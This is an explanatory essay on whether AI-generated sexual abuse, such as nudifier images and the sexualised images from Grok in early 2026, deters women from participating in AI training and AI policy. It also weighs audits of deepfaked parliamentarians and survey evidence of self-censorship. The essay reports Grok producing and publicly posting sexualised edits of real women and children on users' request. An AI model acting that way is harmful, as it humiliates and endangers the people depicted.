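# Chilling effects of generative AI abuse on who participates in shaping AI

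## What a chilling effect is and how it could reach AI

Generative AI abuse is the use of AI-made text, images, audio or video to harass, threaten or humiliate a person or group. Its best-known form is fake sexual pictures of real women. In May 2026 Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister of Italy, published an AI-generated picture, already circulating on social media, that showed her in underwear. Euronews' *Meloni's AI warning highlights Europe's fight against 'nudification' apps* (2026) presents her post as a warning that anyone can be targeted.

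Such pictures are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments, covers NCII in a 2026 guide for legislators, *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery*. The guide reports that NCII came from hidden cameras and vengeful former partners long before AI, and that generative tools have since brought a surge of it. It uses the term more widely than the definition above, to include possession, threats to distribute, and degrading pictures of clothed people.

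A nudifier is a tool that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe nearly 200 such programs. They are built on freely available face-swapping models and let a user with no technical skill make an image within minutes. The EU agreed to ban nudifiers in the same week as Meloni's post, and AI providers have until 2 December 2026 to show that they comply, according to Euronews (2026).

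A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or activity because they fear harm or punishment. It often takes the form of self-censorship, but a frightened person may also close an account, turn down an appointment or leave a job. The phrase comes from American law. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Supreme Court used it to strike down anti-communist statutes, so the fear in question was fear of the state (Chen, 2026, *Book review*). Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist at York University in Toronto, has done much to extend the idea to private abusers. In *Online Abuse, Chilling Effects, and Human Rights*, Penney (2020) argued that opponents of online harassment laws, who had long warned that such laws would chill speech, had overlooked the speech that harassment itself suppresses.

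Official bodies now tend to treat the effect as a fact. The IPU guide asserts that AI-generated NCII chills people across society. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) writes that women in visible public roles face more sexualised attacks, and that the attackers mean to deter them from taking part. The attackers' intent does not show that their targets are in fact deterred. As evidence of that, Ding and Suresh point to interviews and testimonials. If the effect is real and falls mainly on women, it could reach AI itself, because training chatbots and making rules for them both depend on who takes part.

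### How people shape a chatbot and its rules

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage, it can produce helpful and useless answers equally fluently. To make helpful answers more likely, developers collect preference data, which consists of people's ratings of AI answers or their choices between them. A typical item contains a question, two answers and a record of which answer the rater preferred. The raters may be paid contractors, volunteers, or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

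Next the developer trains a reward model on those choices. This is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, its prediction of how highly people will rate that answer. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If seven raters in ten choose A, training pushes the gap between the two scores towards 0.85. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high scores become more likely.

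A reward model of this kind gives each answer a single score, however much the raters disagreed. It learns the balance of opinion among its raters, but its scores don't show who those raters were. Some developers train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Many now have an AI system do part of the rating against written principles, which gives fewer people a say through ratings and more influence to whoever writes the principles.

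The other route is through government. Governance input is whatever reaches the people who set rules for AI. It comes through elections, public consultations, expert bodies, campaigns and sampled publics (groups of citizens chosen by lot or quota to deliberate or answer questions). Some of these channels make participants much more visible than others. A candidate's face appears on posters, and an expert adviser's usually appears on a web page. People can often answer a consultation by giving little more than a name, and members of a survey panel may never appear in public.

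### The claim in five links

The worry about AI is really a chain of separate claims:

1. Abusers target a particular group.
2. Members of that group withdraw from some activity because of it.
3. The withdrawal extends to using AI, giving feedback on it, or working on AI policy.
4. Those who leave hold different views from those who stay.
5. The difference changes a model or a rule.

Any link can fail while the others hold. If each of the five links had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance. The links are probably not independent, but the calculation illustrates the risk of treating strong evidence for the first as evidence for the last.

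Meloni's case has the first link but not the second, because she responded to the fake by publishing it. The case of Dominique O'Rourke, a Canadian member of parliament, shows how the chain can break one step later. In January 2026, after the uproar over sexual images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, O'Rourke paused her posts on the social network X. She stayed in the policy debate, however, and the IPU guide records that she publicly condemned the images as sexual violence that same month. It is also far from clear that fear had anything to do with the pause. She may have been boycotting X, which would not be a chilling effect under the definition above.

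The best-documented case of abuse around a policy post is that of Nina Jankowicz, a researcher on state-sponsored disinformation whom the Biden administration chose to lead a new Disinformation Governance Board in the Department of Homeland Security. According to Citron and Penney's *Empowering Speech by Moderating It* (2024), prominent media outlets and influencers began attacking her within a day. Strangers circulated her contact details and doctored videos of her, and sent threats of rape and death while she was nine months pregnant. Her attackers did not need generative AI to do this. The administration closed the board, Jankowicz resigned, and she shut her Twitter account and kept silent for months. Citron and Penney call this self-censorship typical of targets. That describes her silence on social media, but she left government after her employer had abolished her job. A policy body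 can lose someone because she is afraid or because an institution wants to be rid of the trouble, and a count of departures won't distinguish between them.

The fourth link depends on the opinions of the people who leave as well as their number. If half the women in a pool of raters leave, but the women would have chosen the same answers as the men, the reward model will be much the same, however bad the reason for their leaving. How much the result changes depends on the share of people missing and how much their views differ from everyone else's. Even when their views differ greatly, the fifth link can fail, because a developer can reweight the remaining data and a ministry can ignore a consultation.

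Many figures on this subject measure a participation gap, which is a difference between groups in how often they take part in an activity. Such a gap is consistent with a chilling effect but is weak evidence for one. Women might use a chatbot less than men because of their occupations, their free time or a dislike of the product, even if nobody has frightened them.

### Silence as calculation, silence as conformity

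The oldest explanation of chilling effects is that people weigh the benefit of speaking against the risk of harm. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces it to the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who set it out in 1978 to explain how fear of the law deters speech. People who are unsure exactly what the law forbids, and who know that courts make mistakes, avoid speech that might be illegal and so give up some that is lawful. More generally, a person speaks when the benefit exceeds p × c, where p is the probability of harm and c is its severity. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove extended the account from legal penalties to privacy harms. It also fits abuse easily, with c covering humiliation, lost work and months of asking websites to take pictures down.

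Deterrence of this sort predicts that withdrawal grows with either number, that people give up the activities which raise their risk and keep the rest, and that they come back when something brings the risk down. (Citron and Penney report a survey in which women said they would take part more online under a harassment law.)

Penney thinks this account is empirically weak because people often do not know the law that is supposed to frighten them, and deterrence has much effect only when punishment is severe and likely to follow quickly. Yet he grants that online threats and personal abuse have these properties. His criticism therefore applies most to vague statutes and least to the case at issue here, in which identifiable or anonymous people attack a woman by name.

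Penney explains chilling effects by conformity rather than calculation. When people are uncertain, or know that others are watching, they look to what others in their position do and copy it. On this view, a chilling effect is compliance with a perceived social norm, and fear of a particular penalty is secondary. *The Conforming Effect*, by Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov, had earlier argued something similar about surveillance, adding that people conform without noticing it. Penney developed the theory in his 2025 book, *Chilling Effects*. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that four factors drive the effect: observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and how much power is behind it.

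Some of the support comes from large-scale behaviour. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Google searches for terms likely to get users in trouble with the government fell by roughly 4 per cent across 41 countries. Penney also found a chilling effect on Wikipedia use. Hardly any of these people can have been threatened, so a calculation of risk explains their behaviour poorly unless they greatly overestimated their own danger.

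The evidence on personal threats is too limited to fully support the theory. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a survey of 1,296 US adults who responded to hypothetical scenarios. A new statute on online speech chilled them least, surveillance chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most. Penney later used these answers to draw what he called the chilling effects curve, on which chill rises with personalisation. But the curve is a quadratic fitted to three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic can pass through any three averages, so its shape adds nothing to the ranking. The scenarios also differ in severity, since receiving a legal demand is worse than hearing about a new law. None of them involves sexual humiliation. It would be surprising if the ranking reversed for a fake nude, but the survey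 doesn't show how large the effect would be.

Conformity theory, unlike deterrence theory, predicts that chilled people may keep speaking but say blander things. Penney uses this against the sceptics Eric Posner and David Sklansky, who took the liveliness of American debate after years of surveillance as a sign that little had been chilled. This matters for AI because a woman might keep rating answers or replying to consultations while shifting towards what she takes to be the expected view, and counting participants would not reveal the change. The prediction also makes the theory hard to disprove. If silence confirms it and continued talk is compatible with it, only a study comparing what people say before and after could count against it.

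In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, Levy (2022) raises a second difficulty, which is that not everyone can conform. Some people differ from a perceived norm in race, gender, disability or criminal record, and others still treat them as different even when they behave like everyone else. If abusers attack a woman for being a woman in public life, expressing milder opinions will not protect her. Levy cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who found that Americans who had been through the criminal justice system were less likely to deal with banks, hospitals, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records, but no less likely to join religious or volunteer groups. Avoiding those institutions moved them further from ordinary social norms. If targets of abuse followed this pattern, they would leave certain venues and carry on elsewhere, with much the same opinions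 as before.

### Hearing about abuse

Abuse might also silence people through indirect exposure, which means seeing or hearing of abuse against others. If it does, many more people could be affected, because one notorious case has a single target but perhaps millions of onlookers. Penney found signs of this in his 2017 survey, where respondents held back when a legal demand had gone to someone in their social network rather than to them. He called this a secondary chilling effect. Women and younger people were more likely to be chilled.

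*Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?* (Alizade, Ellger and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why news of attacks on politicians might put off women more than men. Women may see that the attacks fall disproportionately on women and infer that they would be next. They may be more averse to risk on average. Or they may dislike what the attacks reveal about politics, that it is a nasty business which rewards conflict over cooperation. The differences matter for AI because a woman who fears being next would probably avoid only the roles that expose her, while one who has concluded that the whole field is nasty may lose interest even in the parts that carry no danger.

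If indirect exposure matters, withdrawal should appear even among women who haven't been targeted themselves, and it should follow publicity more closely than actual risk. Comparing targets with non-targets would make this effect hard to detect, because the non-targets have read the same news.

### Those who stay, and those who speak up

Two other hypotheses predict little withdrawal, or even greater participation. The first is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who entered or stayed in a group rather than from any change in its members. Women who go into politics or other public work know roughly what abuse to expect, and those who could not bear it have mostly chosen other work. Alizade and colleagues call this a thick skin. They cite a Portuguese study by Magalhães and Pereira in which women candidates were less averse to risk than men, and Dutch work that found no difference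 between male and female members of parliament.

On this view, a study of sitting politicians or established researchers would correctly find almost no chill among them, because the loss would occur earlier, among people who never applied. Alizade and colleagues call this a pipeline problem. In their German survey experiments, reading about attacks on politicians did not lower willingness to stand among women with a strong interest in politics, but there was suggestive evidence that it did among women with little interest. Wood (2026), in *The Consequences of Violence for Women's Candidacy in Legislative Elections*, is more pessimistic, arguing from a global analysis that violence in the months before an election reduces women's share of the candidates. Both studies concern political violence, most of it offline. A fake nude may work differently because it threatens reputation and dignity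 more than life, and can come from a classmate as easily as from a political enemy.

The way survey respondents are selected can also make the chilling effect look larger than it is. Many surveys of people targeted by abuse use a convenience sample, made up of people reached through available networks, who may not represent any wider population. If the network is a helpline or a campaign group, the respondents may be the people whom abuse harmed most.

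The second hypothesis, mobilisation, is that threat makes some people more active. Alizade and colleagues cite a study by Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo on women's political ambition under threats to policies that matter to them, and one by Kreft on women's organising in the face of wartime sexual violence. In both, threat could raise engagement. The hypothesis predicts more activity aimed at the source of the threat. In AI, that would mean more women in campaigns and consultations about deepfakes, with no particular change in those about, say, copyright or military use.

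Mobilisation and withdrawal can happen together and cancel out in an average. If ten of a hundred participating women drop out and ten others start writing to their representatives, the total stays at a hundred, but the mix of temperaments and opinions may have changed a good deal. Finding no change in numbers therefore doesn't settle the fourth link of the chain. Meloni's post is only one case, and it fits selection and mobilisation equally well. It also fits the simpler explanation that a prime minister has a staff, a police guard and a national audience, which most targets lack.

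### What a photograph changes

Older kinds of intimate-image abuse required a real intimate image. Citron and Penney describe the case of a law graduate they call Joan. A man, presumably a hotel employee, filmed her in the shower with a hidden camera and demanded more pictures. When she refused, he sent the video to her classmates and colleagues, whom he apparently found through LinkedIn. A nudifier needs only a photograph of the clothed person, as Ding and Suresh note, and the IPU guide lists social media, professional websites and campaign materials among the places to find one. Many of these tools stamp their output as fake, but the pictures still damage reputations and health even when nobody is deceived.

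This changes the calculation behind deterrence. A person who fears a libel suit can lower p by saying less. A person who fears a nudifier gains much less from silence, because the tool works from a picture of her, whatever her opinions. Silence may still help a little, by giving strangers less reason to think of her. But in the school cases that the IPU guide reports from 28 countries, the culprits were often fellow pupils, which doesn't suggest that the children were targeted for speaking in public. Becoming less visible might help more, for example by taking photographs down, locking accounts, writing under a pseudonym, or declining to join a panel or appear on a staff page. The protection is partial, because other people also take and post pictures, and being less visible can hurt a person's career. Joan deleted her LinkedIn profile knowing that she would need it if she ever wanted to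 change jobs.

If people do respond in this way, deterrence would affect the two routes into AI differently. Asking a chatbot a question or rating its answers for pay requires no public photograph, so fear that a stranger will digitally undress them gives people little reason to stop. Standing for parliament, advising a ministry or fronting a campaign usually does require one. Deterrence would therefore damage governance input more than preference data. Preference data would suffer comparably only if something broader put people off, such as a distaste for AI products in general, which might spread to women who have never feared for their own pictures.

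## Audits of who is targeted

Researchers can count the targets of fake sexual pictures by searching the places where the pictures circulate. These audits test the first step in the argument for a chilling effect, the claim that abusers target a particular group. Unlike surveys, they don't depend on who agrees to respond, and they find fakes that the targets have never come across. Their main weakness is that auditors count quite different things under similar names, and people then tend to cite the broadest count as if it measured the narrowest category.

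### The Grok episode of January 2026

In late December 2025, X let users edit any picture on the network with one click, using Grok. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that making and sharing a sexual fake of someone used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph of the target, generating the picture in private, and posting it. On X, anyone can ask Grok for a fake in a public thread, where the photograph is often already posted. Grok posts its picture in the same thread, so a single request both makes the fake and publishes it.

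When a user replies to a woman's post by asking Grok for a fake, the image appears beneath her photograph, where she and her followers can see it. A fake made with a nudifier may instead stay on one man's computer for years. The visibility of Grok's fakes makes a chilling effect more plausible, because a woman can't be frightened by an image she never learns of. The abuse is also more closely tied to speaking in public, because the fake is made from her post and published beneath it.

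On 31 December Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

The most quoted figure for this peak, three million sexualised images, comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online hate. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65 per cent) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712 of all the images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales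 up to about 23,000.

The Center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not collect the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not separate edits of real people from pictures of invented ones. It states that the findings do not show how many images were made without consent or began as sexualised photographs. Later writers have omitted these limits and made claims that the data do not establish. Fontana and colleagues cite the estimate as millions of images of real people, and a policy brief on European parliamentarians, discussed below, calls all three million non-consensual deepfakes.

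Conger and colleagues, reporters at the New York Times, made a separate and more cautious estimate. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, probably showed women in a sexualised way. This figure also doesn't show how many images were non-consensual, though the reporters saw many requests to undress women in real photographs. They compare it with MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its height in 2023. If one in twenty of the 1.8 million images were a non-consensual edit of a real woman, Grok would have published 90,000 of them in nine days. There is no serious doubt that the episode was large, but nobody knows the number of victims.

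### Grok after the restrictions

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, neither measure covered Grok's own app and website at the time, and users could still make sexual images there in private.

Fontana and colleagues collected data from 19 February, after both changes, to 27 March. X had refused their formal request for data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the latest exchanges. This produced a roughly random sample of 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which Grok seemed to have complied with a user's request for an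 intimate picture of a real person. One researcher reviewed all of them alone, to limit how many people saw the pictures, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with retrievable images. Excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture gives 2.94 per cent.

Some of the missing pictures may have been abusive, because X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. If all 1,436 had been sexual fakes, the rate would be a little under 6 per cent. The larger uncertainty is what counts as intimate, since three annotators who labelled a test sample disagreed about some cases.

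The 65 per cent and 3 per cent figures measure different things, so the gap between them should not be read as the effect of the restrictions. The Center counted every photorealistic person in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate pictures of real people. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the restrictions and do not claim to know whether the rate rose or fell, but they show that the abuse continued on every day of the period. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

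The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of all cases, or roughly 34 each. X could therefore have cut the daily rate noticeably by removing those nine accounts.

Of the targets, 80.9 per cent were feminine-presenting and 19.1 per cent masculine-presenting. An AI model assigned these labels, which matched those of human annotators 99.5 per cent of the time. The percentages count a person once for each conversation in which users targeted them, so the singer Billie Eilish, targeted in 28 conversations, counts 28 times. In 85.9 per cent of the conversations, users targeted only one person.

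The breakdown by public role is much less reliable. The model labelled 25.1 per cent of the targets as content creators, 23.9 per cent as celebrities, 22.7 per cent as private individuals and 5.3 per cent as politicians, with adult performers and a mixed category making up the rest. But it chose the right role only 52 per cent of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed with each other. Fontana and colleagues treat 22.7 per cent as a conservative figure because some people in the other categories may be private individuals. But the figure could equally be too high, if the model labelled small-time content creators as private. It still supports the weaker conclusion that Grok's users also target people who are not famous.

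Politicians account for 97 appearances and Donald Trump for 20 conversations, so he may make up about a fifth of the politicians' total. Women lawmakers are therefore a small part of this material, but they are also a tiny part of the population, so their individual risk may still be far above average.

### Counting in parliaments

To calculate an individual's risk, an auditor needs to know how many people could have been targeted, which most counts don't include. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found files on the message board 4chan for adapting image generators to the likenesses of 141 female celebrities. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* reports explicit deepfakes of thirteen Dutch women. Neither number can be turned into a rate. Parliaments are easier to audit because they publish complete lists of their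 members.

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank founded by Nina Jankowicz, carried out the first such audit in 2024. The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* describes how researchers searched eleven deepfake sites for the names and nicknames of everyone in the US Congress and found 25 women and one man. That was nearly one in six of the women and, according to the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, one in 386 of the men. The Markup reports more than 35,000 "mentions" of intimate imagery, while the organisation's own statement calls them "instances". A site can mention one video on many pages, so the number of mentions may be very different from the number of instances.

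Benjamin Shultz, who had worked on that project, extended the method to Europe for Agora Digitale Transformation, a think tank in Berlin. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) covers the 5,872 sitting members of the lower or only chambers of all 27 EU national parliaments. Between 16 and 20 July, Shultz searched for their names on 160 sites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities, or candid sexual photographs of women. He found matches on 36 of the sites for 138 women and nine men in 22 countries. These were 7.3 per cent of the women and 0.2 per cent of the men, according to *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* (Saliou, 2026).

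Shultz also fitted a statistical model that controlled for age, seniority, political leaning, a guess at migration background, and whether the country had a law on deepfakes, and found that the odds of a match were 33 times higher for women than men. Odds and probabilities are almost the same when an event is rare, so women were roughly 33 times more likely to have a match.

Performers who share a politician's name could distort the result. Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names, and seven of them belonged to real adult performers. At that rate, a search for 5,872 names would produce about 400 false matches, far more than the 147 people in the final count. Politicians' names may match performers' names less often than invented ones do, but the count still depends on how well he removed the wrong people. Any he missed would probably be mostly women, given what these sites contain,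 and would exaggerate the gap between the sexes.

In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise for the 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), searching 200 sites. It found 50 members, of whom four were men and 46 were women, about one in six female MEPs. This search covered more sites than the first, so the results don't establish that MEPs run more than twice the risk of national politicians.

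### "Depicted in or associated with"

Both Agora briefs describe the people they count as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The second half of that phrase does most of the work. Shultz and colleagues sorted the matches for MEPs into five codes:

| What the auditors found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated imagery live on a site | 8 |
| A "gateway" page about the member, with links to AI generation tools | 22 |
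| A page, raw material or forum request naming the member, still findable | 11 |
| A search record whose content is no longer findable and may never have existed | 37 |
| A search record from a site that the authorities have removed | 26 |

One member can fall under several codes, so the numbers add up to more than 50. Only eight MEPs, all women, had live manipulated imagery. The first three codes together cover between 22 and 41 people, so the auditors found only dead search records for the other 9 to 28 members.

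Some of those dead records are traces of pictures that once existed. Others may come from sites that list politicians' names to attract visitors from search engines, a possibility the auditors raise. The records can outlast the pictures. Shultz could still retrieve 47 records of the deepfake site CFAKE through Google's programming interface more than a month after the authorities seized the site. Yet Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) notes that the researchers could not find them through an ordinary Google search, so the records are unlikely to frighten anybody.

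Gateway pages are harder to classify. A typical one shows a politician's portrait and biography beside a link to a nudifier, and some rate the women's bodies and link to their social media accounts, according to Tech Times UK. The pages contain no intimate imagery. Shultz reasonably argues for including them because a visitor can make the fake within a few clicks and keep it on his own computer, where no search would find it. The pages are also hostile in themselves, and a woman who discovers one about herself has reason to be alarmed. But a gateway page is evidence only that someone has invited others to make a fake, and readers who hear that one in six women MEPs has been "deepfaked" will think that fakes of all these women have been made.

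The same distinction applies to the national parliaments. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports that researchers found fake pictures or videos in 38 cases, although its headline describes all 147 members as targets. A few of the 38 may be ordinary photo edits made without AI. On this narrower count, about 2 per cent of women in national parliaments and 3 per cent of women MEPs had live fakes on the sites searched.

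The gap between women and men is larger when only live fakes are counted. Eight of the nine men in the national audit appeared only in dead search records, so at least 37 of the 38 members with live fakes were women. Women in parliament were therefore nearly eighty times as likely as men to have a live fake, if not more. Because at most one man had one, a few more cases could change this ratio a great deal, but the direction is the same in Congress, in both European audits and on X. The evidence that abusers single out women is among the strongest in this field.

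The live count misses everything outside the listed sites. Shultz thinks deepfake producers have moved to less visible places since the authorities began closing the big repositories. An audit of this kind would not find fakes in private chats or in the private version of Grok. The true number of women depicted in deepfakes could easily exceed Agora's widest figure.

### Seniority, party, age and ethnicity

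Among women in the national parliaments, ministers and party leaders were substantially more likely to be targeted than ordinary members. Shultz concludes that political success harms women in a way it does not harm men. Prominent women also appear in more photographs and on more web pages of every kind, so fame rather than power may attract the abuse. The distinction matters little to a woman deciding whether to accept a promotion, since the post brings both.

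Party seems to have little effect on who is targeted. The American Sunlight Project found no difference between Democrats and Republicans, and the affected MEPs come from seven political groups, from The Left to the nationalist ESN. Shultz and colleagues do not give a count for each group, so the risk could still differ between them. If abuse falls evenly across parties, any withdrawal it caused would reduce the number of women of all political views, and would shift the balance between the sexes more than the balance between left and right.

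The audits disagree on age. Younger members of Congress were more likely to be targets, but age predicted little in an earlier, smaller search of two dozen sites for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Shultz describes that search in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an essay for the European Digital Media Observatory with the same title as the September brief.

The largest gap in these audits is ethnicity. Agora's September audit used an online service that guesses a person's origins from their name, and Shultz acknowledges that doing this across so many countries is difficult. In the eight-country search, legislators' estimated migration background did little to predict who was targeted, but this is weak evidence that risk is equal. A black Frenchwoman with a common French surname, for example, would probably count as having no migration background, and such errors tend to hide real differences.

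### Countries with deepfake laws

The eight-country search and the September audit also produced conflicting results on deepfake laws. In the eight-country search, legislators were meaningfully less likely to appear on deepfake sites if their country had an explicit law against such material, which Shultz took as a sign that prohibition can deter. In the September audit, which covered all 27 EU countries, members from countries with such laws were no less exposed. Shultz now attributes this to weak enforcement rather than bad policy.

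Neither interpretation follows from the data. The first result covers only eight countries, so one or two unusual ones could have produced it. The second analysis did not measure enforcement, so it cannot distinguish unenforced laws from ineffective ones. Both analyses also have a timing problem. Italy criminalized spreading deepfakes only in October 2025, and a search in July 2026 would pick up any older picture still online. Abusers and websites are often outside the politician's country, and its laws may never reach them. Parliaments alarmed by fakes of their members might also pass laws sooner, in which case countries with laws would tend to have higher exposure. Testing whether laws work requires comparing the same places before and after the rules change.

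### What the targets knew and did

An audit of a website may find deepfakes of a woman who does not know they exist. Jankowicz learned of deepfakes of herself in 2023 through a Google Alert, according to The Markup. Her researchers contacted the offices of all 26 affected members of Congress, and most of the pictures disappeared soon afterwards, for reasons the researchers could not explain. None of the audits measured how many targets already knew about the fakes. Surveys, by contrast, miss any fakes that respondents have not discovered.

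None of the auditors checked whether the targets changed their behaviour. They could have compared the speeches, posts and later careers of members with and without fakes, but they would have needed to know when each woman found out, and a search during one week in July doesn't provide those dates. None of the audits covers AI researchers, policy advisers or the people who rate chatbot answers, so targeting remains unmeasured for most of the people who shape AI directly.

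The public reactions that followed the audits look more like mobilisation than silence. Lena Schilling, an Austrian MEP and one of the targets, spoke to the press about the abuse. Rochel reports that 119 MEPs signed an open letter demanding tougher enforcement of the coming EU ban on nudifiers. The auditors found only 50 members with any exposure, so at least 69 of the signatories were not among them. The signatories also argue that every young woman considering a political career must now allow for the possibility of such a fake. An audit of sitting members can't test that claim, because it concerns indirect exposure.

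## Surveys and testimony on withdrawal

Researchers have mostly studied withdrawal by asking people directly, because an audit can find a fake of a woman but doesn't show whether she posted less or turned down a job because of it. Many women say that abuse has made them hold back, and their answers are the main evidence for the second link in the chain. However, most of the surveys asked about online abuse in general rather than AI abuse, and several reached people through organisations that campaign against such abuse.

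### The UN Women survey

The most quoted figures come from a survey commissioned by UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. A team led by Julie Posetti, a journalism professor at City St George's, University of London, ran it in five languages between 27 August and 13 November 2025. The team sought responses from human rights defenders, activists, journalists, and writers on human rights. UN Women, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the International Center for Journalists and their partners sent the questionnaire through their networks, and recipients passed it on. Of the 1,588 people who began it, 874 answered all the key questions. The published results cover the 641 women among them, who came from 119 countries.

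The survey used a convenience sample. The partners included groups that work on journalists' safety and on gender equality, so women with bad experiences may have been more likely to receive the questionnaire and to finish it. The team had a good reason for using trusted networks, since an open link would have let abusers respond too. It acknowledges that the results can't be generalised, but thinks many of the patterns may apply more widely.

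Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Tipping point* that 70 per cent of the women they surveyed had experienced online violence in the course of their work. They define online violence broadly, to include insults, threats, surveillance and the publication of home addresses. They then asked the women whether, as far as they knew, any of it had involved AI. Of the 558 who answered, 23.8 per cent (about 133) said yes. The rate was 30 per cent among writers and other public communicators, 28 per cent among human rights defenders and activists, and 19 per cent among journalists.

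Many targets can't tell whether people or a program wrote the hostile messages they receive. They may overlook AI-written abuse or blame AI for a campaign that people ran by hand, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the one reported.

Deepfakes make up a fairly small part of the total. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a second brief from the same survey, gives a figure of 6 per cent for "deepfakes or manipulated images/video", a category that could include ordinary photo editing. That is about 38 women, so no more than roughly three in ten of those who reported AI-assisted abuse can have meant a deepfake. UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* gives deepfake imagery and manipulated content as its examples of what nearly one in four women had faced, which would lead most readers to think deepfakes are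 far more common among these women than they are.

According to the second brief, 41 per cent of the women censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19 per cent did so at work. The social media rate was 45 per cent among journalists, 43 per cent among defenders and activists, and 50 per cent among writers and other communicators. All three rates can exceed the overall rate because women who chose more than one profession were counted in each.

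These percentages appear to include women who had not been abused. Three-quarters of the journalists had experienced online violence, so if only they reported self-censorship, about 60 per cent of the abused journalists were censoring themselves. Even if the survey over-represented badly affected women so much that the true rate was half that, nearly one in three abused women journalists would still be censoring themselves.

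Euronews reported the 41 and 19 per cent figures under the claim that AI-powered abuse is pushing women out of public life. But the women were describing reactions to online violence of every kind, and most did not know of any AI involvement. Neither brief gives a separate self-censorship rate for women who had experienced AI-assisted abuse. Journalists reported AI-assisted abuse less often than defenders and activists did, yet censored themselves slightly more. This is only weak evidence against AI being the main cause, because the two groups overlap too much for the comparison to prove anything.

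The briefs also leave out the answers of the 210 men who completed the survey. If 41 per cent of the men had also censored themselves, online abuse would still be damaging public debate, but there would be no sign that it was silencing women more than men. The survey is therefore evidence that abuse chills some women in public life, but not that women's share of the debate is shrinking.

### From 30 to 45 per cent

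The questionnaire closely followed one from 2020, on which UNESCO based its study *The Chilling*. The earlier survey covered only women journalists, so the comparison is limited to them. In 2020, 30 per cent of 714 women journalists said that they censored themselves on social media, compared with 45.3 per cent of 351 in 2025. The second brief describes this rise of 15 percentage points as a 50 per cent increase, which is correct in relative terms.

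Posetti and colleagues checked the rise with a two-proportion z-test. This test compares the gap between two percentages with the gap that chance alone would typically produce between two random samples of the same sizes:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the fraction for the combined samples, about 0.35. The denominator is 0.031, so chance would typically produce a gap of about three points. The observed gap is nearly five times that, and the team reports a z of −4.93. If both samples had been random and the true rate had not changed, a gap this large would occur about one time in a million.

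But neither sample was random, and the test accounts only for chance variation in random sampling. Suppose that 30 per cent of women journalists censored themselves in both years. The second survey would still have produced 45 per cent, and the same z-score, if the women who censored themselves had been about twice as likely as the others to answer it.

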